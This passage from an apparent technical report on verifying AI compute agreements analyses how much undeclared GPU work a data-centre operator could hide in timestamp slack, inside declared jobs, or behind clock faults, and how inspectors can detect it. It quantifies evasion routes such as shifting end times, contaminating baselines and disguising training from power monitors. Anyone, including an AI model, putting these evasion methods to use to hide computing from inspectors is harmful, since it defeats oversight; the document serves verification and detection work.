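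The operator can also obtain the grid's frequency history, so he could invent a power trace for Tuesday and add Tuesday's real frequency readings to it. The frequencies would match perfectly, but the match would not establish when the power readings were made. The inspector can make this forgery harder by recording the waveform of the current, since its size shows how much the site is drawing and its cycles show the frequency. To fake that recording, the operator would have to construct a waveform that combines a false load with the right frequency. If he had to commit to the data every minute, he would have to construct it almost in real time.

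## How much timing slack a forger has

*Timing slack* is the range over which an operator could move a recorded time without contradicting any other record. Frequent commitments stop him from rewriting his records months later, but they don't make the records more precise. If a program reads the power meter every 30 seconds, for example, he can still record whichever end time within that interval suits him. An inspector can calculate the slack for each recorded time and how much undeclared computing would fit into it.

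### Treating records as limits

Most records limit the difference between two times. For example, if a job's recorded start time has an error bound of 2 seconds, the job started at most 2 seconds before or after that time. Cause and effect also limit these differences. A job can't send a packet before it starts, so its start time minus the time of its first packet is at most zero.

These limits add up along a chain of events. In an example from Hunsberger's (2004) tutorial, if a second event comes at most 30 units of time after the first, and a third at most 40 after the second, then the third comes at most 70 after the first. When several chains connect the same two events, the one with the smallest total gives the tightest limit.

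Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, developed this idea into a general method. The inspector draws each event as a point and each limit as an arrow. "*B* comes at most 5 seconds after *A*" becomes an arrow of length 5 from *A* to *B*. Lengths can be negative, so "*B* comes at least 10 seconds before *A*" becomes an arrow of length −10 from *A* to *B*. One extra point stands for a fixed time, such as 14:10:00, so that clock times can be expressed as differences from it.

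The inspector can then apply two rules:

- The limits are consistent if no cycle of arrows adds up to less than zero. Adding the limits around a cycle gives the most by which an event can come after itself. A total of −12 would mean that the event came at least 12 seconds before itself, which is impossible.
- The shortest path from the fixed point to an event gives the event's latest possible time. The shortest path back, with its sign reversed, gives the earliest.

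Dechter and colleagues proved that any time between an event's earliest and latest possible times fits at least one complete timeline that satisfies every limit. A forger can therefore pick any time in that range for one event, as long as he chooses the other times to match.

### The slack in one job's end

Suppose a rack unit's reading is high at 14:10:00 and low at 14:10:30. Its clock may be wrong by 1 second either way, so the power fell between 14:09:59 and 14:10:31. The inspector has also tested the servers and found that their power falls no more than 5 seconds after a job's computation ends. Measured in seconds from 14:10:00, the limits are:

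| What the inspector knows | Limit |
|---|---|
| The power fell by 14:10:31 | fall − 14:10:00 ≤ 31 |
| The power fell no earlier than 14:09:59 | 14:10:00 − fall ≤ 1 |
| The job ended no later than the fall | end − fall ≤ 0 |
| The job ended at most 5 seconds before the fall | fall − end ≤ 5 |

The path from 14:10:00 to the end of the job goes through the fall and has length 31 + 0 = 31 seconds, so the job ended by 14:10:31. The path back has length 5 + 1 = 6 seconds, so the job ended no earlier than 14:09:54, which leaves a forger 37 seconds of slack.

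Now suppose a switch recorded the job's last packet at 14:10:12, give or take 2 seconds. The job can't have ended before it sent that packet, so it ended no earlier than 14:10:10, which cuts the slack to 21 seconds. The fall in power now can't have come before 14:10:10 either. The latest possible time for the packet, 14:10:14, doesn't help, because the job may have kept computing after it stopped sending data.

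The scheduler's entry has a little more room than the event itself, because the entry has its own error bound. With a bound of 2 seconds, any recorded end from 14:10:08 to 14:10:33 would be consistent with the other records. If the entry is 14:09:50, the job ended by 14:09:52 at the latest, 8 seconds before the fixed point. Two cycles are now negative:

- Through the packet, the total is −8 + 0 − 10 = −18 seconds.
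- Through the fall in power, the total is −8 + 5 + 1 = −2 seconds.

Each negative cycle is a set of limits that can't all be true. According to *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018), a standard algorithm produces either a possible timeline or a negative cycle that proves there is none. The inspector can show that cycle to the operator and ask which limit is wrong. The 2-second contradiction would disappear if the servers sometimes took 7 seconds to power down, but the 18-second one would disappear only if the error were much larger.

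### Clocks, sequence numbers and alternatives

Giving every clock its own fixed point can tighten the limits. Suppose a meter's clock may be wrong by up to 60 seconds. By that clock, power rose between 09:00:00 and 09:00:30 and fell between 14:10:00 and 14:10:30. If the inspector allows for the 60 seconds separately at each end, the power may have been up for between 5:07:30 and 5:12:30. If nobody adjusted the clock in between, measuring both times from the meter's own fixed point cancels the error, as with any duration measured on one clock. The duration is then between 5:09:30 and 5:10:30, a range of one minute instead of five.

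In the same arrangement, without outside records, no path leads from UTC to any event on the site, so a forger could shift all the site's timestamps together by any amount. A single time anchor accurate to 2 seconds would limit the shift at that moment to 2 seconds in either direction.

The order of records can also limit a forger's slack. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) adds the line numbers of logs and the row numbers of databases to forensic timelines, because these usually show the order in which a program wrote the entries. It also describes "event time bounding", an older technique in which an investigator infers when an undated event happened from the dated events before and after it. In the earlier example, Slurm accepted job 48,212 at 00:11:40 and job 48,214 at 00:19:05. If those times are true, the submission of job 48,213 has at most 7 minutes and 25 seconds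 of slack, whatever its own entry shows. Dreier and colleagues note that mainstream timeline programs don't store a range for each timestamp, so an inspector would probably need separate software for this work.

Other records leave a choice between two limits. If a job's servers were awake when it started, power should rise within seconds, but if they were asleep it may take a minute. Dechter and colleagues explain such cases with a story about two commuters:

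- John left home between 7:10 and 7:20. He travels by car in 30 to 40 minutes or by bus in at least 60.
- Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10. He travels by car in 20 to 30 minutes or in a carpool in 40 to 50.
- John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home.

John can't have taken the bus on a day when Fred used the carpool. If John took the bus, he arrived at 8:10 or later. If Fred used the carpool, he left by 7:30, so John arrived by 7:50. The cycle adds up to −20 minutes. The other three combinations are possible.

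An inspector can test every combination in the same way, but each new choice between two limits doubles the number of combinations, so 20 choices give about a million. The inspector is better off first settling as many choices as possible from other evidence, such as the servers' boot messages. Without such choices, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of events, so 100 jobs with six events each need about 216 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

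### From slack to GPU-hours

Slack matters to an agreement if chips could do undeclared work in it. Suppose the operator records a job's end at the earliest time the other records allow, and the chips actually keep working until the latest. They can do undeclared work for the whole of the slack without contradicting any record. The same can happen at the start of the job. If job *j* uses *g* GPUs and has a slack of *s* at each boundary, then

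*hidden GPU-time ≤ the sum over all jobs of 2 × s × g*.

Consider a site with 10,000 GPUs, or 240,000 GPU-hours a day, that runs 100 jobs a day on 1,000 GPUs each:

| Slack per boundary | Hidden GPU-hours per job | Hidden GPU-hours per day | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 11.7 | 1,167 | 0.5% |
| 30 seconds | 16.7 | 1,667 | 0.7% |
| 37 seconds | 20.6 | 2,056 | 0.9% |
| 15 minutes | 500 | 50,000 | 21% |

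The last row is roughly what remains if the inspector's only independent record is a utility meter with 15-minute intervals.

With 30 seconds of slack, an operator could in principle accumulate enough GPU-hours to reach the draft treaty's approval threshold, about 2,800, in less than two days. The prohibited level is 100 times higher. Reaching it would take about 168 days at that slack, but less than six days with 15 minutes of slack.

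These figures are upper limits, and a real operator would get less. To reach them, he would have to use the full slack at every boundary. The slack comes in 30-second fragments, and a training program would need part of each one to start and load its model. If that took 20 seconds, the daily total would fall from 1,667 GPU-hours to about 556. The hidden work also has to run when the scheduler lists the machines as free. If declared jobs fill 99.5% of the site's capacity, only 1,200 GPU-hours a day lie outside them, however large the slack is.

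On a busy site, a forger may have more slack than the meter's polling interval suggests, because the meter can't show when one job ended and the next began if the power doesn't fall between them. The inspector then has to calculate the slack from network records and other logs.

### Why short jobs leave more room

Each job adds two boundaries, so many short jobs leave more slack than a few long ones that use the same amount of computing. With 30 seconds at each boundary, the slack compares with the length of the job as follows:

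| Length of job | Slack as a share of its length |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% |
| 2 hours | 0.8% |
| 5 hours 10 minutes | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 0.01% |

Automated research produces very short jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent run 700 experiments in two days to improve the training of a small language model. With 30 seconds of slack at the start and end of each job, 700 experiments leave 11.7 hours of slack for each GPU they use, compared with one minute for a single two-day run. Timing checks on an agreement that restricts AI research would therefore be weakest when agents do the research.

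The regularity of such experiments can partly make up for this. According to the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch*, each of the agent's training runs lasts exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 an hour. If power readings show that the chip was busy for 62 minutes, 12 runs account for 60 of them. Only the extra two minutes and the one minute of slack at the two ends of the block need explaining, a total of three minutes, compared with 12 if the slack of each run were added up separately. Loading and testing the models might explain the extra two minutes.

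The number of jobs alone is a poor guide to the slack, because the formula also includes the number of GPUs. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on one GPU cluster, 95% requested a single GPU. If 95 of a site's 100 jobs use one GPU each and the other five use 1,000 each, the small jobs contribute less than 2% of the slack. An inspector with limited time should start with the large jobs.

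Two other studies also found many small jobs and a few large ones that use a disproportionate share of the computing. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found that on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California, jobs that ran on several machines lasted about two hours on average in most size groups. Thirty seconds of slack at each boundary is less than 1% of a two-hour job.

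*SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used for developing language models, where most jobs finished within tens of minutes. Jobs that users canceled dominated its GPU time, while failed jobs took only 0.3%. This makes an inspector's work harder because canceled jobs have the least certain end times, since their chips may keep working past the recorded end.

### Repeated small shifts

An operator who uses a little slack in every job creates a pattern that the inspector can detect. Suppose the delay between a job's recorded end and the fall in power varies from job to job with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the operator records one end 2 seconds early, nobody will notice. But the average delay over *n* jobs has a standard error of only

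*5 / √n* seconds,

which is 0.25 seconds for 400 jobs. If the operator records all 400 ends 2 seconds early, the average moves by eight standard errors.

An inspector who investigates any change of more than three standard errors would notice a consistent shift of 0.75 seconds. The 10,000-GPU site runs 400 jobs in four days. If its operator keeps every shift below 0.75 seconds to avoid notice, the most he can hide falls from 1,667 GPU-hours a day to about 42.

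The scatter depends on how often a program reads the meter. If it does so every 30 seconds and jobs end at random moments, the wait for the next reading alone has a standard deviation of 8.7 seconds. The standard error for 400 jobs is then at least 0.43 seconds.

If a forger moves half the end times 5 seconds earlier and half 5 seconds later, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises from 5 seconds to about 7, which is easy to see in 400 jobs. Changing only a few entries is harder to detect. If he moves 20 of the 400 end times by 10 seconds, the average changes by only 0.5 seconds and no single entry stands out. He gains about 56 GPU-hours over the four days if each job uses 1,000 GPUs.

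#### What the baseline has to be

To detect a shift in the average, the inspector must know what the average should be. If they estimate it from 400 earlier jobs, that estimate has its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35 seconds. The smallest shift they can detect rises from 0.75 to about 1.1 seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the delays vary independently. If the scheduler's clock is half a second slow for a whole day, all of that day's jobs share the error, and adding more jobs from the same day won't average it out. The delays must also be comparable over time, since a software update or a new model of server can change the average without any forgery.

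Above all, the earlier jobs must have accurate times. If an operator has recorded every job's end time 2 seconds early since the first day, the baseline will include that shift, and later jobs with the same shift will match it. The inspector should therefore measure the baseline on jobs they watch with their own clock and meter, and repeat the measurement with little warning.

Kimpson found the same weakness in his chip monitor, which learns what declared work looks like from a reference recording. He tested the effect of an operator training a model while the inspector makes that recording. When training made up about 5% of the part of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all of the hidden training that most resembled declared work. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so there was no sign that it had failed. Kimpson recommends that the inspector control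 how the recording is made, spread it over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

### Undeclared work inside a declared job

Timestamps can't reveal undeclared work that runs entirely within a declared job's interval. Suppose the 512-chip job really runs from 09:00 to 14:10, but its chips spend part of that time on undeclared work. The scheduler's entry is true, the power rises and falls when it should, and the bill shows the right number of hours. The undeclared work has no start or end of its own in these records, so reducing the slack from 30 seconds to one millisecond wouldn't help an inspector detect it.

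A forger may have plenty of slack inside the intervals, because honest jobs often leave their chips idle. On the Polaris supercomputer, Cornelius and colleagues found that about 75% of jobs used their GPUs for at most half of their running time. On Perlmutter, average GPU use was highest in jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs, at only 47% to 48%. Both machines serve many kinds of science, whereas a company that trains large models has more reason to keep its chips busy. In *SAKURAONE*, large jobs used their GPUs heavily, but small ones spent most of their time below 20% GPU use.

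Even modest idle time inside jobs adds up to more than the slack at their boundaries. If the declared jobs fill the 10,000-GPU site but leave their chips idle 10% of the time, the unused time comes to 24,000 GPU-hours a day, 14 times what 30 seconds of slack per boundary allows. Low use is too common for an inspector to treat it as proof of cheating.

To counter this, the inspector must either credit only the time an efficient run would need or measure what the chips are doing during the job. Three papers from 2026 examine how much the inspector could gain from power measurements.

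### What power measurements add

#### A probe on each chip

Kimpson's current probe can detect a change of work in the middle of a job. In his test, a single H200 chip ran declared inference (producing text with a trained model), with hidden episodes of training that lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

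Each alarm supplies the boundary that the other records lack. The inspector can add that boundary to the network of limits and look for other events that happened at the same time, such as a burst of traffic or a command in a server's log. But an alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. In the same test, the monitor also stayed in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work.

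The result may not carry over well to a large site, because the test used one chip and one small model with 168 million parameters, while a commercial operator may run many models under changing loads. The inspector would have to record every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left one kind out, the monitor raised alarms on all work of that kind. The recordings would also have to cover more than one day. In one check, a monitor that relied on single-day recordings flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

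#### One meter for the whole facility

Putting a probe on every chip may be impractical, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter on a facility's supply. Many chips training one model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their combined power rises and falls at the same rate. The rate changes as machines slow down or warm up, so the researchers used a method that tracks a changing frequency.

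In simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Detection was similarly poor when each reading was averaged over a full second, at 32% even with 20 readings a second. The readings at Trieste, taken every 30 seconds, would be far too infrequent.

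A false-alarm rate of 1% per five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the results over longer periods. The method then detected 87% of simulated runs within a day, even with the most effective disguise they tried. It would have raised a false alarm on only about one in 1,000 days of honest operation. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

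These tests used simulated data, not data from a real facility. The simulation's training part is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The method also responds to any load with a similar regular cycle. It can place training only within a period of minutes, so it can't replace a chip probe for determining when an episode began.

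#### Total energy

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an inspector can get only a weak limit on the amount of computing from the electricity bill, because the energy per operation varies too much.

In measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip, an operation in one common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden operation in an 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. An inspector who sees only the total energy can't tell how much of it the declared work used, so they have to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered hidden work. The chip's idle power also varied by about 41 watts in these measurements, which leaves more room for hidden work.

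The worst case comes when declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity. As a share of that capacity, the energy then allows hidden work of

*0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16*,

where 0.26 is the contribution of the varying idle power. Hidden work also has to fit into the remaining 58% of the chip's time. It does, because the chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast, and 2 × 0.58 is also 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because the unit is what the chip could do in the slower declared format.

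This upper limit assumes that everything favors the operator at once, which may not be possible. The researchers therefore also ran pairs of tests on a real chip. Each pair had one honest run and one with hidden work, and both runs used the same total energy. The most hidden work in any pair was 0.41 of declared capacity. The true maximum for hidden work, when only a power meter is used and the declared number format is checked, is thus between 0.41 and 1.16 of declared capacity.

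The limit falls as the inspector learns more:

| What the inspector can also rely on | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared number format only | 1.16 |
| Also rerunning the declared work at the same chip speed | 0.34 |
| Also assuming that hidden operations cost at least as much as in two tested language-model programs | 0.071 |
| Also excluding the idle power of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 |

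The second row depends on knowing how fast the operator's chip was running, and Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for this is ready to use. Without such a method, the limit stays near 1. The third row is an assumption about the hidden work, which the inspector can't see.

All these figures are for one type of chip, and the researchers leave the calculation for a whole facility open. If the strictest limit, 0.059 of capacity, held across the 10,000-GPU site, it would come to about 14,000 GPU-hours a day. That is more than eight times what 30 seconds of slack per boundary allows, but the limit also covers work hidden inside declared jobs, which the slack calculation does not.

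## Telling a forged time from a clock fault

Honest data centers also record impossible times, and some are off by far more than an error bound can explain. In *Experience with using the Parallel Workloads Archive*, Feitelson, Tsafrir and Krakov (2014) describe errors in job logs they collected from supercomputers over more than a decade. In the log of DataStar, a machine in San Diego, 12 of 96,089 jobs appeared to start before being submitted, and 87 appeared to end before they started. These counts exclude discrepancies of less than a minute, which can come from clock differences or slow messages between machines.

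*Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) reports larger errors in the logs of a supercomputer in Illinois, which recorded both jobs and the programs that ran within them. In 0.6% of node-hours (a node-hour is one machine working for one hour), a program's recorded time was before its job, and in 0.8% it was after. Some recorded times were 30 days too early or 70 days too late. An inspector who treated every contradiction as forgery would have accused both sites of forging records.

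### Innocent causes and the patterns they leave

Each common fault leaves a pattern that the inspector can look for, and most leave evidence somewhere else:

| Cause | Pattern in the times | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight-saving change or wrong time zone | A shift of exactly one hour, or of the difference between two zones | The device's settings and the legal date of the change |
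| Lost time server | Each clock drifts away at its own rate, then returns to the right time | Missing replies in the synchronization log |
| Restart with a dead clock battery | Wrong dates, often by years, from the restart until the first synchronization | Boot messages and the battery itself |
| Leap second | A difference of up to one second around midnight UTC at the end of June or December | The published list of leap seconds |
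| Delayed batch import | Many records with the same late arrival time | The database's log of the outage |
| Replaced meter | A drop in the running total and one lasting change of offset | The meter's serial number and the utility's work order |

#### Time zones and daylight saving

A wrong time-zone setting once led an expert to accuse the police of planting evidence. Digital Detective's *Introduction to Time Zone Identification* describes a British case in which illegal images on a suspect's computer had timestamps four hours after the police seized it. The computer was set to Pacific Time instead of GMT, so Windows added eight hours when it converted local times to UTC. The files actually dated from four hours before the seizure.

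A time-zone error may also show in the daily pattern of activity. In another San Diego log, activity seemed to peak between evening and midnight and to be lowest from 10 to 11 in the morning. Feitelson and colleagues concluded that software had probably recorded UTC instead of local time.

Clock changes can also make recorded durations wrong. When US clocks go back from 02:00 to 01:00 in autumn, a job that runs from 00:30 to 02:30 lasts three hours, but subtracting the local times gives two. For a 512-chip job, the error understates usage by 512 chip-hours. NLR, a US laboratory, avoids the ambiguity by exporting its Slurm times with their offset from UTC, which is six or seven hours depending on the season.

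#### Time servers and synchronization software

Clocks that lose contact with their time server drift apart rather than shifting together. If one runs 10 ppm fast and another runs 5 ppm slow, they will drift apart by 1.3 seconds in a day and 39 seconds in 30 days.

But if the server keeps answering after its own reference clock fails, its clients' clocks also move together. This happened on 6 December 2025 at the Gaithersburg campus of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025), all the internet time servers there relied on a single atomic clock, which failed with a jump of about −10 milliseconds. One server detected the jump and stopped giving out the time. Most of the others continued because the error was too small to trigger their automatic checks. NIST's servers on two other campuses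 were unaffected, so anyone who compared them with the Gaithersburg servers could have found the error.

Synchronization software can itself introduce clock errors. In the pipeline experiment described earlier, Sharma and colleagues set the clocks by hand on servers in a single rack, but automatic synchronization services then shifted some of the clocks, causing offsets of over 600 milliseconds. The researchers had to turn the services off and check the clocks before each run. The earlier table of error bounds allows only half a second for a clock, so an inspector should measure a site's clocks before relying on that allowance.

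#### Dead batteries

If a computer's hardware clock has a dead battery, the machine may restart with a default date from years ago and keep it until it reaches a time server. Few forgers would choose such a date, so a clock fault is the more likely explanation.

Attempts to repair this fault can cause a different one. Kaspersky's *Wrong system time and insecure Secure Time Seeding* describes a Windows feature, added in 2015, that corrects a badly wrong clock without contacting a time server. Journalists linked the feature to sudden clock jumps, and Slashdot's *Windows Feature That Resets System Clock Based On Random Data* quotes their account of a server in a Norwegian data center whose clock jumped 55 days ahead. The server tracked phone numbers as they moved between carriers, and many people could not make calls. An inspector who expected a dead battery to produce only old dates might have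 mistaken this jump for tampering.

#### Leap seconds

Leap seconds have caused failures lasting much longer than a second. In 2012, one crashed Reddit and other websites and disrupted the airline Qantas's booking system, according to China Science Daily (许, 2026). An inspector might find restarts and missing records at many unrelated sites around the time of such a leap second.

An operator can't plausibly blame a leap second for an error in recent records. *Bulletin C 72* (2026), from the IERS, which announces leap seconds, confirms that there have been none since the start of 2017 and will be none in December 2026. The next possible date is the end of June 2027, after the new rule takes effect. The only exception is if a faulty time server announces a leap second by mistake, which the synchronization log should show.

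#### Late imports and new meters

An outage usually delays records without changing their event times. But if the importing software fills in missing event times with arrival times, a whole day's jobs may appear to have happened within a minute. A real backlog contains every record of that type from the outage, including those that don't matter to the agreement, and not just one convenient job.

A new electricity meter usually starts its running total near zero. If the old meter stopped at 1,284,300 kilowatt-hours and the new one first reports 12, subtracting the old reading from the new one gives an impossible negative usage. Blue Waters had similar breaks in its storage and network counters, each affecting about 0.1% of node-hours. The inspector should also ask how much time passed between the old meter stopping and the new one starting, since a site drawing 2,400 kilowatts uses 1,600 kilowatt-hours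 in 40 minutes.

### Questions that separate a fault from a forgery

A simple clock fault affects everything on that clock, not only convenient entries. An error in one entry but not in its neighbors, as with the backdated job 48,213 in the earlier example, therefore rules out a simple clock fault. It doesn't rule out a software fault, because Slurm's repair of "runaway" jobs, for example, changes only the jobs it repairs.

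A synchronization log that shows only small offsets rules out a large clock error, unless someone falsified the log. If the log for the night in question is missing, someone may have concealed it, but the logging may also have failed along with the clock. At NIST, some of the monitoring equipment failed at the same time as the atomic clock.

*Did the error start and end with a known event?* A restart, a power cut or a legal clock change can explain when an error began. The explanation is stronger if the operator could not choose the date, because a forger can wait for a convenient event and blame it. The inspector should therefore check for the other effects the supposed fault would have had. For example, if a dead battery caused the error, the machine's other logs should have the same wrong date after the restart.

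An error that moves a job across a deadline in the operator's favor can suggest forgery, but some honest faults will do the same by chance. Inspectors will notice those faults more often because they look hardest at entries near a deadline. Operators also have more reason to find and fix faults that count against them, so the faults that remain may tend to favor them without any deceit.

A false time can also be deliberate but unrelated to the agreement. Administrators of a Swedish supercomputer sometimes entered false submission times to move a job up the queue. Feitelson and colleagues identified these cases by comparing the entered submission time with the one encoded in the job's number. The answers to all four questions might correctly indicate forgery in such a case, even though the administrators were only helping a user.

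#### A virus mistaken for tampering

A New Zealand murder case shows why an inspector should test an innocent explanation before rejecting it. The prosecution argued that Mark Lundy had killed his wife and daughter at about 7 p.m. on 29 August 2000. The family computer had apparently shut down at 10:52 p.m., which would contradict this if his wife had turned it off. Kerr (2013) recounts in *Lundy (Appellant) v The Queen (Respondent)* that a police expert said someone could have falsified the shutdown time. The expert also found system files out of sequence, which suggested to him that someone had been "playing around" with the settings.

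Defense experts later said that a virus on the computer could have disordered the files, according to the Privy Council's 2013 summary of the appeal, *Mark Lundy (appellant) v The Queen (respondent)*. The NZ Herald reports that one of them traced the virus to an email received six weeks before the murders. When he deleted it, the files returned to their correct order. At the retrial, the police expert said that manipulation was only a possibility and that the disordered files had nothing to do with the shutdown time.

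The Privy Council quashed the convictions because of this and other disputed scientific evidence. The second jury also convicted Lundy, but by then the prosecution was arguing that the murders happened in the early hours of the next morning, so it no longer needed the shutdown time to be false. The original computer evidence had shown that tampering was possible and that something was unusual, but this did not prove that anyone had tampered.

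### How much one anomaly proves

The chance that an anomaly is due to forgery depends on how common both forgery and faults are. Suppose that 1% of sites forge records, and that a certain check finds an anomaly in 5% of honest site-months (one site's records for one month) and 60% of forging ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 site-months, the results would be:

| Result | Forging | Honest | Chance of forgery |
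|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| No anomaly | 40 | 9,405 | 0.4% |
| One anomaly | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Two independent anomalies | 36 | about 25 | 59% |

An anomaly is 12 times as common at a forging site as at an honest one, so each one multiplies the odds of forgery by 12. The odds rise from 1:99 to 12:99 after one anomaly and 144:99 after two. An inspector who accused the operator after two anomalies would still be wrong about two times in five.

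The four questions help because they identify anomalies that honest sites rarely produce. Suppose a single entry with a false time, no matching fault in any log and a benefit to the operator occurs in 0.1% of honest site-months and 30% of forging ones. One such anomaly would raise the probability of forgery from 1% to 75%. A one-hour shift on the night of a clock change may be equally common at both kinds of site, and the probability would then stay at 1%.

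The assumed share of sites that forge timestamps matters just as much. If it were 10%, one ordinary anomaly would raise the chance of forgery to 57% instead of 11%. Two rival governments may disagree about that share and so draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

#### When anomalies share a cause

The calculation for two anomalies works only if a fault that causes one doesn't make the other more likely. If a time server fails, the clocks on all the machines that follow it may be wrong. An inspector who counted 20 wrong clocks as 20 independent anomalies would multiply the odds by 12 twenty times and become certain of forgery because of one broken server.

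How strongly a second anomaly suggests forgery depends on how much more common it is at forging sites than at honest ones, among sites that already have the first. Suppose that 50% of honest sites with one wrong clock also have another, compared with 60% of forging sites. The second wrong clock then multiplies the odds of forgery by only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which raises the chance of forgery from 11% to 13%. Treating the two wrong clocks as independent evidence would have raised it to 59%.

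Shared causes can be hard to recognize. At NIST, the clock failure, an unexplained server shutdown and the loss of monitoring equipment happened at about the same time. Sherman described the other failures as coincidental, but a common cause, such as a problem with the building's power, would be natural to check for. An inspector at a data center could easily count a clock jump and a gap in the monitoring as two separate signs of tampering, even if they had the same cause. Before combining anomalies as evidence, the inspector should list the time servers, power supplies and software that the affected machines share.

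### The attribution problem

An anomaly such as a mismatched hash could come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a computer's memory, or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. An agreement needs a rule for responding to such anomalies. Treating them all as malfunctions weakens deterrence, because cheaters know they can use that excuse. But if inspectors treat every technical fault as a violation, the agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives". Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

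In the model Cankaya uses, deterrence works when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose an operator would gain 4 units from forging, lose 10 if caught, and have a 60% chance of producing an anomaly. The expected loss is 6, so forging isn't worthwhile. If he can explain away half of those anomalies, the expected loss falls to 3 and forging becomes worthwhile.

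The opposite rule would produce mostly false accusations. If one site in 100 were forging times, then at the rates above the 99 honest sites would produce about 59 anomalies a year and the forging site about seven.

#### Trial periods and agreed steps

Cankaya proposes testing the system before relying on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps for handling an anomaly, each involving more disclosure and investigation than the last. The series should reliably end with the anomaly attributed to either error or malice. If a job's recorded time looks suspicious, the operator might first explain it, then hand over the synchronization log, then let the inspector test the machine, and finally have part of the job rerun.

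Missing data fails the check outright, so it would not need these steps. An investigation would follow if a rerun gave a different result or if the two sides' computers gave conflicting results for the rerun.

A trial period would have to be long. Measuring a 5% fault rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 456 independent site-months, or 38 sites for a year. Rare anomalies are the most incriminating, but measuring how often they occur takes even more data. It would take about 3,000 site-months without a single case to show, with the same confidence, that honest sites produce a given anomaly in fewer than 0.1% of months.

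As with the baselines discussed earlier, an operator who plans to cheat could cause extra faults during the trial so that later forgeries look normal. A trial with only honest behavior also can't show how often forgery produces an anomaly, so the parties would need to have people forge records as a test.

Cankaya also suggests a budget for certain faults, which would raise suspicion only above an agreed rate. That budget is meant to stop the inspector's equipment from leaking secrets through deliberate faults, but a similar one could apply to clock anomalies. If the limit were two anomalous months a year, about 2% of honest sites would exceed it, as would more than 99% of sites that forged every month. But an operator who needed only one false time in a year could hide it within the budget, so inspectors would still have to examine anomalies below the limit.

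#### What the proposal lacks

The steps of an investigation have not yet been defined. Cankaya treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly political and leaves it out of the design, but asks readers what procedure would satisfy both sides and what it could borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons agreements. There is also no agreed standard of proof, and no one has decided who would judge whether the operator's explanation meets it.

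*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, offers part of an answer, based on a study of 33 arms control treaties. The researchers propose that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically, because states rarely demand a formal challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. With the invented rates above, 89% of the inspections triggered by a single anomaly would be at honest sites. That might be acceptable if everyone understood that an automatic inspection was not an accusation. The researchers don't settle how sensitive the triggers should be.

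Some anomalies will remain unexplained whatever steps the parties agree on. A 1995 log from San Diego records one job as starting at 13:04:08, before its submission at 13:59:38, and ending at 14:03:13. Feitelson and colleagues list several ways to correct the record, any of which might be wrong. If the start time is right, the job lasted 59 minutes. If the job started at the recorded submission time, it lasted less than four minutes. On 512 chips, the first duration gives 504 chip-hours and the second gives 31. In such cases, an agreement could require inspectors to count whichever figure is worse for the operator, without deciding whether anyone had lied.

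## Record-keeping rules that make times checkable

A detailed synchronization log might have shown which of the San Diego job's times was wrong, but neither of the common time programs writes one by default. Before the first inspection, an agreement therefore has to specify which records the operator must keep and how accurate their times must be.

### What an agreement should require

The easiest rule is to record every time in UTC, or in local time with its UTC offset. This would have prevented the time-zone puzzle in the Supercloud records, and it removes the ambiguity in the hour that repeats when clocks go back in autumn. Inspectors still have to check that the operator follows the rule. According to Mondaq, Luxembourg's financial regulator tested transaction reports that should have used UTC and found some in local time.

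The operator should also state an error bound for each source and say which event its timestamp marks. The same Slurm start time can have a bound of 2 seconds or 62, depending on which event it marks, as the earlier table shows. Stating the bound in advance prevents the operator from widening it later to explain away a contradiction. The agreement should set a maximum bound for each type of source so that the operator can't choose an overly wide one from the start.

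Synchronization logs let the inspector test the clock's share of that bound. The operator should turn on detailed logging on every machine that timestamps a record, and keep the logs as long as the records. A log that adds one 150-byte line a minute takes up about 0.2 megabytes per machine per day.

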